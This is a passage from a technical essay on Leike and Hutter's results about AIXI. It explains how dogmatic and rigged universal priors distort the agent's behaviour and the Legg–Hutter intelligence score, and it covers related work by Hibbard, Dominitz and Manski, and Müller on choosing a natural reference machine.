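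As long as the agent follows $\pi$, these odds never change, because both hypotheses give any history $h$ that agrees with $\pi$ the same probability, $\nu_\pi(h)=\xi(h)$. The agent's belief in $\nu_\pi$ is therefore

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which is 10/11 at the first step and still 10/11 after a trillion steps. Yet the agent does learn. Inside $\xi$, weight moves toward the environments that predict the percepts well, and $\nu_\pi$ improves in step because it copies $\xi$. On-policy convergence holds as always, so the agent's estimate of what $\pi$ earns becomes accurate. It just never gets any evidence about what happens after a departure.

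Now compare the agent's options after a history $h$ that agrees with $\pi$. Let $\alpha$ be the action that $\pi$ prescribes and $\beta$ any other action. If the agent takes $\alpha$ and goes on following $\pi$, both hypotheses predict the same reward. If it takes $\beta$, it gets 0 in case $\nu_\pi$ is true and at most 1 in case it isn't. So

$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha)\;\ge\;V^\pi_\xi(h), \qquad V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon.$$

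The theorem is that the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one whenever the expected value of $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology".

Leike later reworked the proof for classes of environments that don't contain the mixture $\xi$ itself. The new proof pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. If $\rho$ is the mixture of the twins, the new prior yields $\varepsilon\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\rho$, and the same argument applies. The result therefore doesn't depend on treating the mixture as one of its own components.

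An outsider may be able to make AIXI abandon $\pi$ by lowering $\pi$'s expected value. In the LessWrong discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter imagines a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI print "I am stupid" at every step. An operator who withholds all reward would eventually push the expected value of doing so below $\varepsilon$, and the agent would then have little to lose by trying something else. But the commenter adds that for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the operator may not be consistent enough, because an occasional reward from a hardware glitch would keep the agent printing the message. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a long horizon, one accidental reward of 1 every 500 steps is more than enough.

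### Any policy can be AIXI's policy

Two corollaries remove the condition for practical purposes. According to the first, for any computable policy and any margin $\delta$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is within $\delta$ of that policy's value in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

The proof uses a $k$ large enough that rewards after step $k$ have less than a share $\delta$ of the total weight. With $\delta = 0.01$, this takes 90 steps if $\gamma = 0.95$ and 4,603 steps if $\gamma = 0.999$. Because the sets of actions and percepts are finite, there are only finitely many histories of up to $k$ steps. The expected value of $\pi$ is positive after each of them, since the mixture always contains an environment that fits the history and yields further reward. These values therefore have a positive minimum, and a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon$ below that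 minimum makes AIXI follow $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps.

To hold AIXI to a policy for a million steps, $\varepsilon$ only has to be about $2^{-30}$ times a constant that depends on the machine. One environment in $\xi$ copies $\xi$ for $j$ steps and then gives reward 1 forever. No history of $j$ steps can lower its weight, for the same reason that nothing lowers the weight of $\nu_\pi$, so the expected value of $\pi$ after $j$ steps is at least that weight. Describing this environment takes a fixed number of bits plus the bits needed to specify $j$, which come to at most about 30 for $j$ up to a million. The indifference prior would need a million-bit key to hold AIXI to a policy for a million steps.

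The second corollary covers agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. The policy doesn't have to be computable, because its choices in those $m$ steps fit into a finite table. For every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones until the agent's lifetime ends. This prior is chosen to suit the policy, unlike the indifference prior, which makes all policies optimal at once. As Leike and Hutter put it in the corollary's title, every policy is an AIXI, which is a problem for a measure of intelligence that gives AIXI the top score.

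### Wrong guesses about a known sequence

Leike and Hutter illustrate the theorem with a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly. For example, suppose the agent guesses each bit before seeing it and earns 1 for a correct guess. If every bit is 0 and the policy $\pi$ guesses 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, it is right one time in three. With $\gamma = 0.95$, its value is between 0.32 and 0.35, depending on where it is in the cycle.

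Give AIXI the dogmatic prior for this policy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and let it run until it has learned the sequence. Its options now look like this:

| Choice | Value if $\nu_\pi$ is true (probability 10/11) | Value if $\xi$ is right (probability 1/11) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following $\pi$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Guess 0 from now on | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

AIXI keeps following $\pi$ and earns a third of the available reward, where tossing a coin would earn half. Its beliefs about the sequence are excellent all the while. It gives the next bit a probability close to 1 of being 0, and two times out of three it guesses 1 anyway. (For the example to work from the first step, the mixture must also expect $\pi$ to earn more than 0.1 early on, before there is much data. If it doesn't, a smaller $\varepsilon$ solves the problem.)

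A single departure from $\pi$ would be enough to end this. If the agent guessed 0 where $\pi$ prescribes 1 and received a reward, the weight of $\nu_\pi$ would drop to zero, because $\nu_\pi$ gave that reward zero probability. A Bayes-optimal agent never tries this experiment. Someone else could force it to, but that would not always work, since a slightly different prior could put its weight on an environment that punishes departures only after the first 1,000 steps. Forced experiments during those steps would not be evidence against that environment.

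### Bandits, Markov decision processes and two exceptions

The same thing happens in much simpler problems than those AIXI was designed for. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several levers with unknown rewards, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling any lever whose expected reward isn't zero. If one lever gives a reward of 0.2 and the other gives 1, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the agent stays with the first, because 0.2 is above the threshold of 0.09. In a Markov decision process, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that yields some reward, such as walking back and forth between two rooms when a third room next door gives five times as much.

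A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even in a harmless environment such as a bandit, which has no traps and where each mistake wastes only one pull. The hell that keeps the agent on the bad lever exists only in its prior, which has to contain such environments because it covers everything computable. In the earlier example with two levers, an agent that gave the better lever less than a 5% chance of being good never tried it. Under a dogmatic prior, the agent won't try that lever even if $\xi$, the ordinary part of the prior, gives it a 99% chance of being good. Leike and Hutter start by asking whether AIXI at least succeeds in every bandit problem, every ergodic Markov decision process and every sequence prediction task. They cannot answer yes to any of these questions, because without further assumptions about the reference machine, AIXI may fail in all of them.

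Leike and Hutter note two exceptions. The first is sequence prediction by an agent with a horizon of one step, which maximizes only the next reward. Hutter had shown that AIXI succeeds at this task, and they comment that such an agent is so hedonistic "that no threat of hell can deter it". The short horizon isn't quite the reason, because $\nu_\pi$ withholds even the next reward if the agent deviates from $\pi$. AIXI deviates because following $\pi$ would earn it almost nothing when $\pi$ is about to guess wrong. Suppose $\pi$ guesses 1 but AIXI has learned that the next bit is 0. AIXI then expects almost no reward for guessing 1 and about 0.09 for guessing 0, so it guesses 0, gets the reward and thereby refutes $\nu_\pi$.

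If the agent instead counts the next three rewards equally, one of them always comes from a correct guess by $\pi$, so the agent still follows $\pi$. An agent with a one-step horizon also still follows $\pi$ in the bandit problem, where the bad lever gives a reward of 0.2 on every pull.

The second exception is Hutter's theorem on ergodic Markov decision processes, which needs both a mixture of only such processes and an effective horizon that grows without limit. An ergodic process can't contain a permanent hell, so the worst that can happen under a prior over such processes is a long detour, and how bad that is depends on the horizon.

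Suppose lever A pays 0.5. The agent gives a probability of 1/11 to the hypothesis that lever B pays 1 on every pull, and 10/11 to the hypothesis that B leads into a corridor with 100 steps of no reward before the agent gets back to the levers. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a corridor of that length is nearly as bad as hell. Trying B is worth about 0.09, at step 1 and at every later step, and the agent stays with A forever. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, the corridor uses up only a share $100/(t+100)$ of the remaining weight at step $t$, so trying B is worth

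$$\frac{1}{11}\cdot 1+\frac{10}{11}\cdot 0.5\cdot\frac{t}{t+100}.$$

After step 900 this is more than 0.5, and never trying B is no longer optimal. Leike's explanation of Hutter's theorem generalizes this calculation. If the horizon keeps growing, an agent can explore the whole environment from scratch at any time with little loss, because the exploration takes up a vanishing fraction of the horizon. With geometric discounting the horizon stays the same length, and Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can then keep a Bayesian agent following a given policy even if the prior contains only ergodic processes.

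AIXI doesn't benefit from this exception, because its prior includes $\nu_\pi$, and a permanent hell is just as bad for an agent with a long horizon.

### Why AIXI has no invariance theorem

The dogmatic prior also corresponds to a reference machine $U'$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $U'$ reads four extra bits at the front of every program. If they are 0000, it runs the rest of the program on $U$. Otherwise it does the same but also compares each action with $\pi$, and after the first mismatch it outputs only blank observations and zero rewards. A program made of coin flips starts with 0000 with probability 1/16, so the ordinary mixture has weight 1/16. Departing from $\pi$ is therefore worth at most 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below $\varepsilon$.

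Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on how many extra bits each machine needs to simulate the other:

| Prior | Bits for $U$ to run $U'$ | Bits for $U'$ to run $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ |
| Dogmatic | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, and $O(1)$ is a constant. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bad machine needs 4 extra bits to run the good one. To run the bad machine, the good one needs a description of $U$, $\varepsilon$ and the policy, and a policy such as "always do nothing" has a very short description.

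By the invariance theorem, switching from $U$ to $U'$ adds at most 4 to the bound on a predictor's errors over all time. The same switch can make AIXI lose two thirds of the reward at every step forever, as in the example with the zeros. No constant bounds that loss, and Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

The proof of invariance breaks down for agents because a wrong hypothesis can predict perfectly and still do harm through what it implies about the actions the agent doesn't take. Changing the machine by 4 bits lowers the weight of an environment by at most a factor of 16, for AIXI just as for a predictor. A predictor recovers from that after four observations that each double the odds in favor of the truth. If such observations never come, the wrong hypothesis is predicting as well as the truth and does a predictor no harm. Neth (2022) writes in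 *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different Solomonoff priors converge in this sense as data accumulate. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis about a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, also contrasts agents with passive learners, who can overcome any bias in a universal prior with enough data, and demonstrates a dogmatic prior that stops a Bayesian agent from exploring.

Leike found a case in which the two machines behave identically, using AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI. AIXI*tl* considers only policies that estimate their own value, and it accepts a policy only after finding a formal proof that the estimate is never too high. Leike's machine runs every program just as $U$ does, but it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a value estimate of 2, which is too high because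 values never exceed 1. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine behaves exactly like $U$ and runs programs for $U$ with 0 extra bits. But a proof that a policy's estimates are never too high would also prove that the search never succeeds, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore never accepts any policy, however much time and memory it has.

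### How contrived the bad priors are

One objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines "should be considered unnatural". In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter expects the problem to arise only in a language designed to produce it, and another suggests using an ordinary language such as C++ with nothing weird added. Someone replied that this instinct is probably right "but that's not a proof".

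The objection has considerable force. On an ordinary machine, an environment's twin, which punishes departures from $\pi$, needs a longer program than the environment itself, because the program must contain $\pi$ and the instruction to punish. If that takes 50 more bits, the twin's prior odds relative to the plain version are about $10^{-15}$, whereas on the dogmatic machine they are 15 to 1 in the twin's favor. An ordinary machine also has programs that *reward* departures from $\pi$, and these are about as short as the ones that punish them.

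However, a prior doesn't have to be nearly as extreme as the one in the example. If an agent gives probability $q$ to hell after a departure, departing is worth at most $1-q$ to it, so it stays with any policy that earns more than that. The better the current policy, the smaller the threat that suffices:

| Value of the current policy | Probability of hell that is enough to prevent a departure |
|---|---|
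| 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

For a policy that earns 0.9, the twin can even be 3 bits more complex than the plain environment, since odds of 1 to 8 give it a probability of 11%. The agent then permanently loses the last tenth of the available reward, a much milder failure than guessing 1 in a sequence of zeros. Priors range continuously from this one to the full dogmatic prior, and no clear line separates the contrived machines from the rest.

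Algorithmic information theory doesn't distinguish the dogmatic prior from other universal priors either. *From AGI to ASI* says that the universal prior "is not an arbitrary choice", because the theory motivates it. The theory does motivate giving shorter programs more weight, but the dogmatic prior does this too, with length measured on $U'$.

Leike and Hutter proved that *some* universal priors are bad. This rules out any argument that AIXI will do well in some class of problems merely because its prior is universal. They did not prove that *typical* universal priors are bad, or that any programming language in actual use gives a bad one. A claim about typical priors would require a way of saying how common the different universal machines are. Markus Müller made the best-known attempt to define one, but he ended up proving that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

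## How the intelligence score depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine, unlike an IQ score, which only ranks a person within a group of people. They called their measure objective, and also unbiased because it is based on computation rather than on the problems one culture or species finds important. But they conceded that "the relative intelligence of agents can change if we change our reference machine". They suggested allowing only reference machines of low complexity, and expected that switching between two such machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents.

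The invariance theorem gives the score some protection, but not much. If two machines $U$ and $U'$ can each simulate the other with $c$ extra bits, the weight of an environment changes by at most a factor of $2^c$, so

$$2^{-c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi)\;\le\;\Upsilon_{U'}(\pi)\;\le\;2^{c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi).$$

With $c=10$, a policy that scores 0.9 on one machine is guaranteed only about 0.0009 on the other. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a factor of a thousand covers most of the range.

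Changing one environment's complexity by a single bit can reverse which of two policies scores higher. Suppose AIXI earns 0.01 more than a rival in an environment of complexity 10, the rival earns 0.30 more in an environment of complexity 15, and they do equally well everywhere else. The simpler environment has 32 times the weight, so AIXI's advantage counts for 0.32 against the rival's 0.30. If another reference machine lowers the second environment's complexity to 14 and leaves the first at 10, the simpler environment has only 16 times the weight, so AIXI's advantage counts for 0.16 and the rival scores higher. The AIXI built for the original machine is then also not balanced Pareto optimal on the new one.

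### One environment can decide the score

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out early how far this can go. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, lets the reader pick any computable environment $\mu$ and builds a universal machine for it. On this machine the one-bit program 1 computes $\mu$. A program that starts with between 1 and $n$ zeros followed by a 1 never halts. After $n+1$ zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program as an ordinary machine would. So $\mu$ has weight 1/2, all other environments together have at most $2^{-(n+1)}$, and for large enough $n$ every policy satisfies

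$$\tfrac12 V^\pi_\mu \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac12 V^\pi_\mu+\varepsilon.$$

If $\mu$ is chess and $n=7$, all other environments together contribute at most 1/256 to the score. Legg and Hutter had used Deep Blue as their example of a specialist with a very low score. If Deep Blue's value at chess is 0.9, it scores at least 0.45 on this machine, while a versatile learner with a value of 0.1 at chess scores at most about 0.054.

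Hibbard saw that the choice of reference machine could also lower AIXI's score. An environment can contain a finite table of the actions AIXI might take in its first $n$ steps, and give AIXI a reward of 0 and some other agent a reward of 1 at each of those steps. If those steps carry most of the discount weight and the reference machine assigns that environment a high prior weight, the other agent outscores AIXI.

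Hibbard also objected that, whatever the reference machine, all but a small part of the score comes from a finite number of environments, so a few lucky early choices in simple environments can outweigh good play in hard ones. The conference version adds two further points, which Hibbard says reviewers discouraged. One is that programs serve here as questions rather than answers, and harder questions should arguably count for more. Legg and Hutter's answer is that a very complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so complexity is not the same as difficulty, and that the weights are there to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses.

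Giving all environments equal weight does not produce a neutral measure. Hibbard considered environments with finitely many states that never return to a state they have left, and gave the same weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is because each environment that gives a reward of 1 for some action in some state has an equally weighted counterpart that differs only in giving 0 there. An agent cannot tell the two apart before it reaches that state, and it never returns to use what it learned there, so learning gives it no advantage over acting at random. This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, a result about optimization algorithms. The journal article *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011) presents it together with the result on biased machines.

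A useful measure therefore has to favor some environments over others. Hibbard wondered whether some universal machine would also make all agents tie under the original measure. The obstacle he saw was that Legg and Hutter count each environment once, no matter how many programs compute it, and he noted that counting each program would remove that obstacle. The 2015 indifference prior counts each program, and it gives all policies with a finite lifetime exactly the same score.

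### A score near zero for AIXI

Leike and Hutter write the score as $\Upsilon_\xi$ to show that it depends on the universal mixture $\xi$. Every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1 because the computable environments include heaven, where every policy receives reward, and hell, where none does. AIXI with the prior $\xi$ has the highest score, and an agent that minimizes expected reward in $\xi$ has the lowest. Achieving the lowest score is as hard as achieving the highest, since replacing each reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns one task into the other.

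Their results, like the dogmatic prior, rely on the fact that a universal mixture stays universal if its weights shrink by a constant factor and one chosen environment gets the freed weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which extends Solomonoff's method, has a closely related theorem. It concludes that if some class of universal machines has good properties for induction, the class cannot leave such weights arbitrary.

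To give AIXI a score near zero, look up the first action it takes and define an environment $\nu$ in which that action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. Now measure intelligence with

$$\xi' = 0.99\,\nu + 0.01\,\xi.$$

AIXI earns nothing in $\nu$, so its score is at most 0.01. Any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Suppose AIXI scored 0.80 under $\xi$ and a policy that starts with another action and then does nothing scored 0.30:

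| Policy | Score under $\xi$ | Score under $\xi'$ |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI built on $\xi$ | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Another first action, then nothing | 0.30 | 0.993 |

A machine like the one used for the dogmatic prior, but with seven extra bits instead of four, has nearly the same effect. It gives $\xi$ a weight of 1/128 and $\nu$ a weight of 127/128.

The proof depends only on AIXI's first action, so the same argument brings the score of any deterministic policy close to zero. The low score is not evidence of poor reasoning, because the agent has to choose that action before it has seen anything. Still, $\Upsilon_{\xi'}$ satisfies the definition of a Legg–Hutter measure.

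### AIXI near the bottom, doing nothing near the top

One can also keep the measure and change AIXI's prior. The first of two steps is to show that computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score that any policy attains. No program computes AIXI, but a finite table can list what AIXI would do in its first $k$ steps, and a program can follow the table and then repeat one action forever. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $k=90$, everything after the table counts for less than 0.01 of the score. Such a table exists, although it would need about $10^{27}$ entries even with only two possible percepts, and nobody knows how to fill it in.

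So a policy that learns nothing during its life can score within 0.01 of the maximum. Legg and Hutter could accept that, because they judge an agent only by its behavior. The score also hardly changes when the agent becomes useless at step 91, which is odder. Hibbard had raised the general issue, noting that an agent needs time to learn a new environment and that one might prefer to measure its value at a later step or in the limit. He also saw the case for measuring from the first step, which rewards agents that learn quickly.

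The second step uses a table of the reward *minimizer*'s actions. A program that follows this table for 90 steps scores within 0.01 of the minimum. Because the program's policy is computable, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate it, with a value within 0.01 of the program's in every environment. This AIXI therefore scores less than 0.02 above the minimum on the original measure. The same agent gets the highest possible score on a measure that uses the agent's own dogmatic prior.

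The dogmatic prior also raises the rank of any computable policy, such as "do nothing". Under the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI does nothing for as long as the remaining rewards matter, so doing nothing scores almost as high as AIXI, which has the top score. But the top score may be low. If doing nothing earns 0.2 on average in $\xi$, it also earns 0.2 under the dogmatic prior (with the weights rescaled to add up to 1), and no other policy can do noticeably better.

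A cruder environment can directly raise the score of a policy that does nothing. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step until the agent acts and 0 from then on, and the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.99. Doing nothing then scores at least 0.99, while a policy that acts immediately scores at most 0.01. With $\gamma=0.95$, a policy that first acts at step 15 scores at most about 0.52.

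Leike and Hutter give another example, in which no deterministic policy has an intermediate score. In an environment with a weight of 0.999, one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. A deterministic policy that starts with the good action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the bad action scores below 0.001. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5. Randomizing fills the gaps on any machine, since an agent can choose at the start, with any probability, whether to behave as the reward maximizer or as the minimizer. The scores then form a continuum, but few people would call a higher probability of picking the right policy a gradual increase in ability.

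### What a fixed machine still provides

Once the reference machine is fixed, the measure is well defined. It gives each policy one score, and the AIXI built on that machine ranks first. Leike and Hutter call the measure "highly subjective" because the ranking depends on the machine.

Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of any two policies that behave differently. Suppose they first differ at step $k$. The buddy environment from the proof about Pareto optimality rewards one policy's choice at that step and punishes the other's. A universal prior that puts nearly all its weight on this environment ranks the rewarded policy higher, and a prior that favors the opposite environment reverses the ranking. This holds even when one policy is AIXI and the other acts at random.

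Legg and Hutter's expectation about simple machines might still be right, because nobody would come across the rigged ones by accident. One argument for it uses an agent's total shortfall, which is the weighted sum, over all environments, of the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value. If the total is 0.001, a change of machine that raises no weight by more than a factor of 8 raises the total to at most 0.008. An agent that does nearly as well as possible almost everywhere therefore stays close to the best attainable score after such a change. But in each mirror-image pair of heaven and hell, every agent falls at least 0.5 short in one of the two environments, so an agent's total can be small only if such environments already have little weight.

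*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) draws a much broader conclusion from the 2015 results. It argues that any claim about the performance of software alone is subjective, because software does nothing until a machine interprets it, and that a theory of intelligence should therefore describe the software and its interpreter together. The Legg–Hutter measure is a poor example of this problem, because a policy is already a complete rule of behavior and has the same value in each environment whichever reference machine is used. The reference machine determines how much weight each environment gets and, through the prior, which policy AIXI follows.

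### How researchers use the score now

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, still use the score to organize their thinking about superintelligence. Their paper *From AGI to ASI* places three kinds of system on this scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the top of the scale. The paper sets no numerical thresholds and calls its use of the score "not literal".

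It discusses the reference machine briefly, in a passage on the theory's shortcomings. It describes the choice of machine as "often considered irrelevant" in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a constant overhead, but says the choice may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, it suggests training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as one can collect.

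The argument about constant overhead is correct for program length and for prediction, but the intelligence score has no limit in which the overhead stops mattering. Seven bits were enough to lower AIXI's score from 0.80 to below 0.01, and no amount of experience would raise it again. The paper also mentions choosing a different machine to weight the measure slightly toward the world we live in. That seems to me a sensible engineering choice, but a deliberately weighted measure is no longer unbiased in the sense that Legg and Hutter claimed in 2007.

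The definitions of AGI and ASI do not depend on the reference machine, since they compare a system with people and would mean the same without the score, but AIXI's place at the end of the scale does. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is guaranteed to outperform more specialized algorithms eventually as a set of benchmarks grows toward all computable tasks. The guarantee holds only if the weights on those tasks match AIXI's prior. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) states the same condition and adds that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because other agents start out knowing a good deal about the Earth. *From AGI to ASI* proposes giving AIXI the same training data before comparing it with a trained system, which is a fair reply.

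In a related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, people or machines continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and each question is graded by the complexity of its pattern. Legg and Hutter noted that this test is less sensitive to the reference machine because every question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives. If the right answer is simpler by 10 bits, it remains the simplest on another machine as long as the simulators that let each machine run the other's programs total fewer than 10 bits. Simulators for real programming languages are usually far longer than that. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) develops a new version of the C-test with a language model as the reference machine.

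### The objection to Occam's razor

The econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the preference for simple environments, whatever the reference machine. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but they find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that the arguments for simplicity in machine learning concern computation and reliable prediction, and do not assume that the truth is simple.

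Legg and Hutter defended Occam's razor with a question from intelligence tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. This is good evidence that we call a preference for simplicity intelligent, but not that the world is simple. Kolmogorov complexity makes "simpler" precise once the reference machine is fixed, but 58 is the simpler answer on a machine with that polynomial as a built-in instruction.

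Some preference for simpler environments is unavoidable. As Hibbard pointed out, infinitely many environments have to share a finite total weight, so the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. But the weights don't have to halve with each extra bit of complexity, and this requirement doesn't determine which environments count as simplest.

Dominitz and Manski also observe that averaging over a prior is only one way to choose under uncertainty. *Maximin* picks the action with the best worst case, and *minimax regret* picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible result. Neither needs a prior, and decision theory does not rank the three methods.

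These alternatives help little, though, when applied to all computable environments. Maximin gives every policy a score of 0, because hell is one of the environments. For regret, consider 16 environments, each with a different secret sequence of four binary actions. The agent gets no reward or information for three steps, and then reward 1 forever if its first four actions match the sequence and 0 forever otherwise. For any policy, at least one of these environments gives it at most a 1 in 16 chance of success. With $\gamma=0.95$, its regret there is at least 0.80. With $\gamma=0.999$, a similar set with sequences of ten actions raises this bound to 0.99. Because every policy has such high worst-case regret, the regret criterion can hardly distinguish good policies from bad ones.

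Dominitz and Manski would probably blame the set of environments. For them, intelligence is the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, one that neither assumes too much nor ignores credible information. They warn that if the set is too large, some bad actions will wrongly count as undominated. The class of all computable environments is an extreme case, since no policy dominates any other over that class. They admit that their proposal moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "realistic".

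## The search for a natural reference machine

The obvious remedy is to pick an ordinary reference machine, since nobody would build a dogmatic one by accident. A measure that aims to be objective then needs a rule for telling the two apart, even if most programmers feel they could do so without one, and the rule must not rest on another arbitrary choice.

### Müller's random walk over machines

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) looked for a rule for choosing the reference machine in the way machines simulate one another. If $s$ is a string of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for $s$, so a random program prints it with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But a rigged machine could print $s$ when its program is the single bit 0, and run whatever follows an initial 1 as a program on the ordinary machine. The rigged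 machine is also universal, and it prints $s$ with probability above 1/2.

The rigged machine can be recognized because it is much harder to simulate than the ordinary one. It needs only one bit to simulate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to simulate it, because the simulator has to contain $s$. Müller hoped that unnatural machines are hard to simulate in general.

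A random walk over universal machines turns this into numbers. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, and whatever it would do with the rest of its input defines the next machine. If only one of the two bits leaves a universal machine, the walk takes that bit. The rigged machine turns into the ordinary one at the first step, but the ordinary machine turns into the rigged one only after a long and particular series of bits. A long walk should therefore spend most of its time at machines that are easy to simulate. If the probability of finding the walk at each machine settled to a fixed value, these values would form a *stationary distribution* and be natural weights for the machines. One could then use them to average a string's probability over all machines, without choosing a reference machine.

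The idea works with two machines. Suppose the ordinary machine turns into the rigged one with probability 1/1024 at each step, and the rigged one always turns back on the next step. In the long run, the walk is at the rigged machine once in 1,025 steps, so that machine gets a weight of about 0.1%.

With all universal machines it fails, because the walk can wander off and never come back. Müller proves this with a machine $M_1$ that cuts its input into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more bits. If a block consists only of zeros, $M_1$ runs the rest of the input on an ordinary machine $U$. Otherwise it just counts the blocks. Once $M_1$ has read a first block that isn't all zeros, it has become a slightly different machine $M_2$, which starts with a count of 1 and expects a block of two bits next. After another such block it has become $M_3$, and so on. All of these machines are universal, since a block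 of zeros always leads to $U$. But the $i$-th block is all zeros with a probability of only $2^{-i}$, so the chance of never reaching $U$ is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

So a walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least a 28.9% chance of never returning there. Any universal machine can turn into any other, so a walk that starts elsewhere can also reach $M_1$ and then never return to it. The probability that the walk is at any particular machine tends to zero, and there is no stationary distribution. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus, because each machine in the series mostly simulates slightly altered copies of itself.

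A smaller set of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one chosen machine whenever a chosen string appears in the input. If the string has 10 bits, the walk is at the chosen machine at least once in 1,024 steps on average, so it cannot drift away from that machine indefinitely. But the weights then depend on the choice of string and machine.

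### Renaming the strings

Müller gives a second proof, which explains the failure better. It uses computable renamings of strings, such as one that swaps $s$ with a string of a million zeros and leaves all other strings alone. Applying a renaming to the output of every universal machine gives the same set of machines in a different order, and they simulate one another exactly as before. A stationary distribution would therefore have to give a string and its new name the same probability. Since renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, infinitely many strings would have the same probability, which could only be zero.

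Restricting the set of machines does not help, because if a set has a stationary distribution, renaming its output strings gives another set that has one too. If a string of a million zeros is probable in one set, some renaming gives a set in which the string $s$ has the same probability. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. Measuring the complexity of the gas's state requires encoding positions and velocities as a string, but there are many ways to do so, and translating one encoding into another is a renaming.

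Müller concludes from this that "all those attempts must fail", including attempts by other methods. This is a good argument, though not a theorem. Comparing only how machines simulate one another provides no basis for choosing one naming over another, and choosing one for some other reason, such as its fit with the physical world, introduces the kind of assumption the method was supposed to replace.

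An agent's actions can be renamed, but its rewards cannot, since 1 is better than 0 by definition. The indifference prior is completely neutral about the names of the actions, so it gives AIXI no basis for choosing one action over another.

### Short simulators in both directions

A more modest proposal, which goes back to Hutter's 2005 book, is to fix a standard machine and allow only machines that it can simulate with a short program. Leike and Hutter also require that each allowed machine can simulate the standard one with a short program. This second requirement excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because that prior's machine needs one extra bit for every step of the agent's life.

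A tight limit gives real protection if the standard machine is a good one. Suppose that on the standard machine, an environment that punishes departures from some policy is 50 bits more complex than its harmless counterpart. If the two simulators total 40 bits, the gap is still at least 10 bits on any admitted machine. The odds of punishment are then at most 1 to 1,024, which deters only an agent that already earns more than about 0.999.

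In practice the limit would have to be much looser. A Python interpreter written in C++, or a C++ interpreter written in Python, takes many thousands of bits. The dogmatic machine for a policy such as "always do nothing" is an ordinary machine with a few extra lines of code, so a limit loose enough to admit both C++ and Python also admits the dogmatic machine.

The deeper problem with requiring short simulators in both directions is that the result depends on the standard machine. If the dogmatic machine is the standard, it simulates itself with 0 bits and the ordinary machine with 4, so it counts as perfectly natural. Short simulators in both directions show only that two machines are close to each other, not which one is natural. Leike and Hutter concede that the requirement "just pushes the choice" to the standard machine.

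### Symmetric priors

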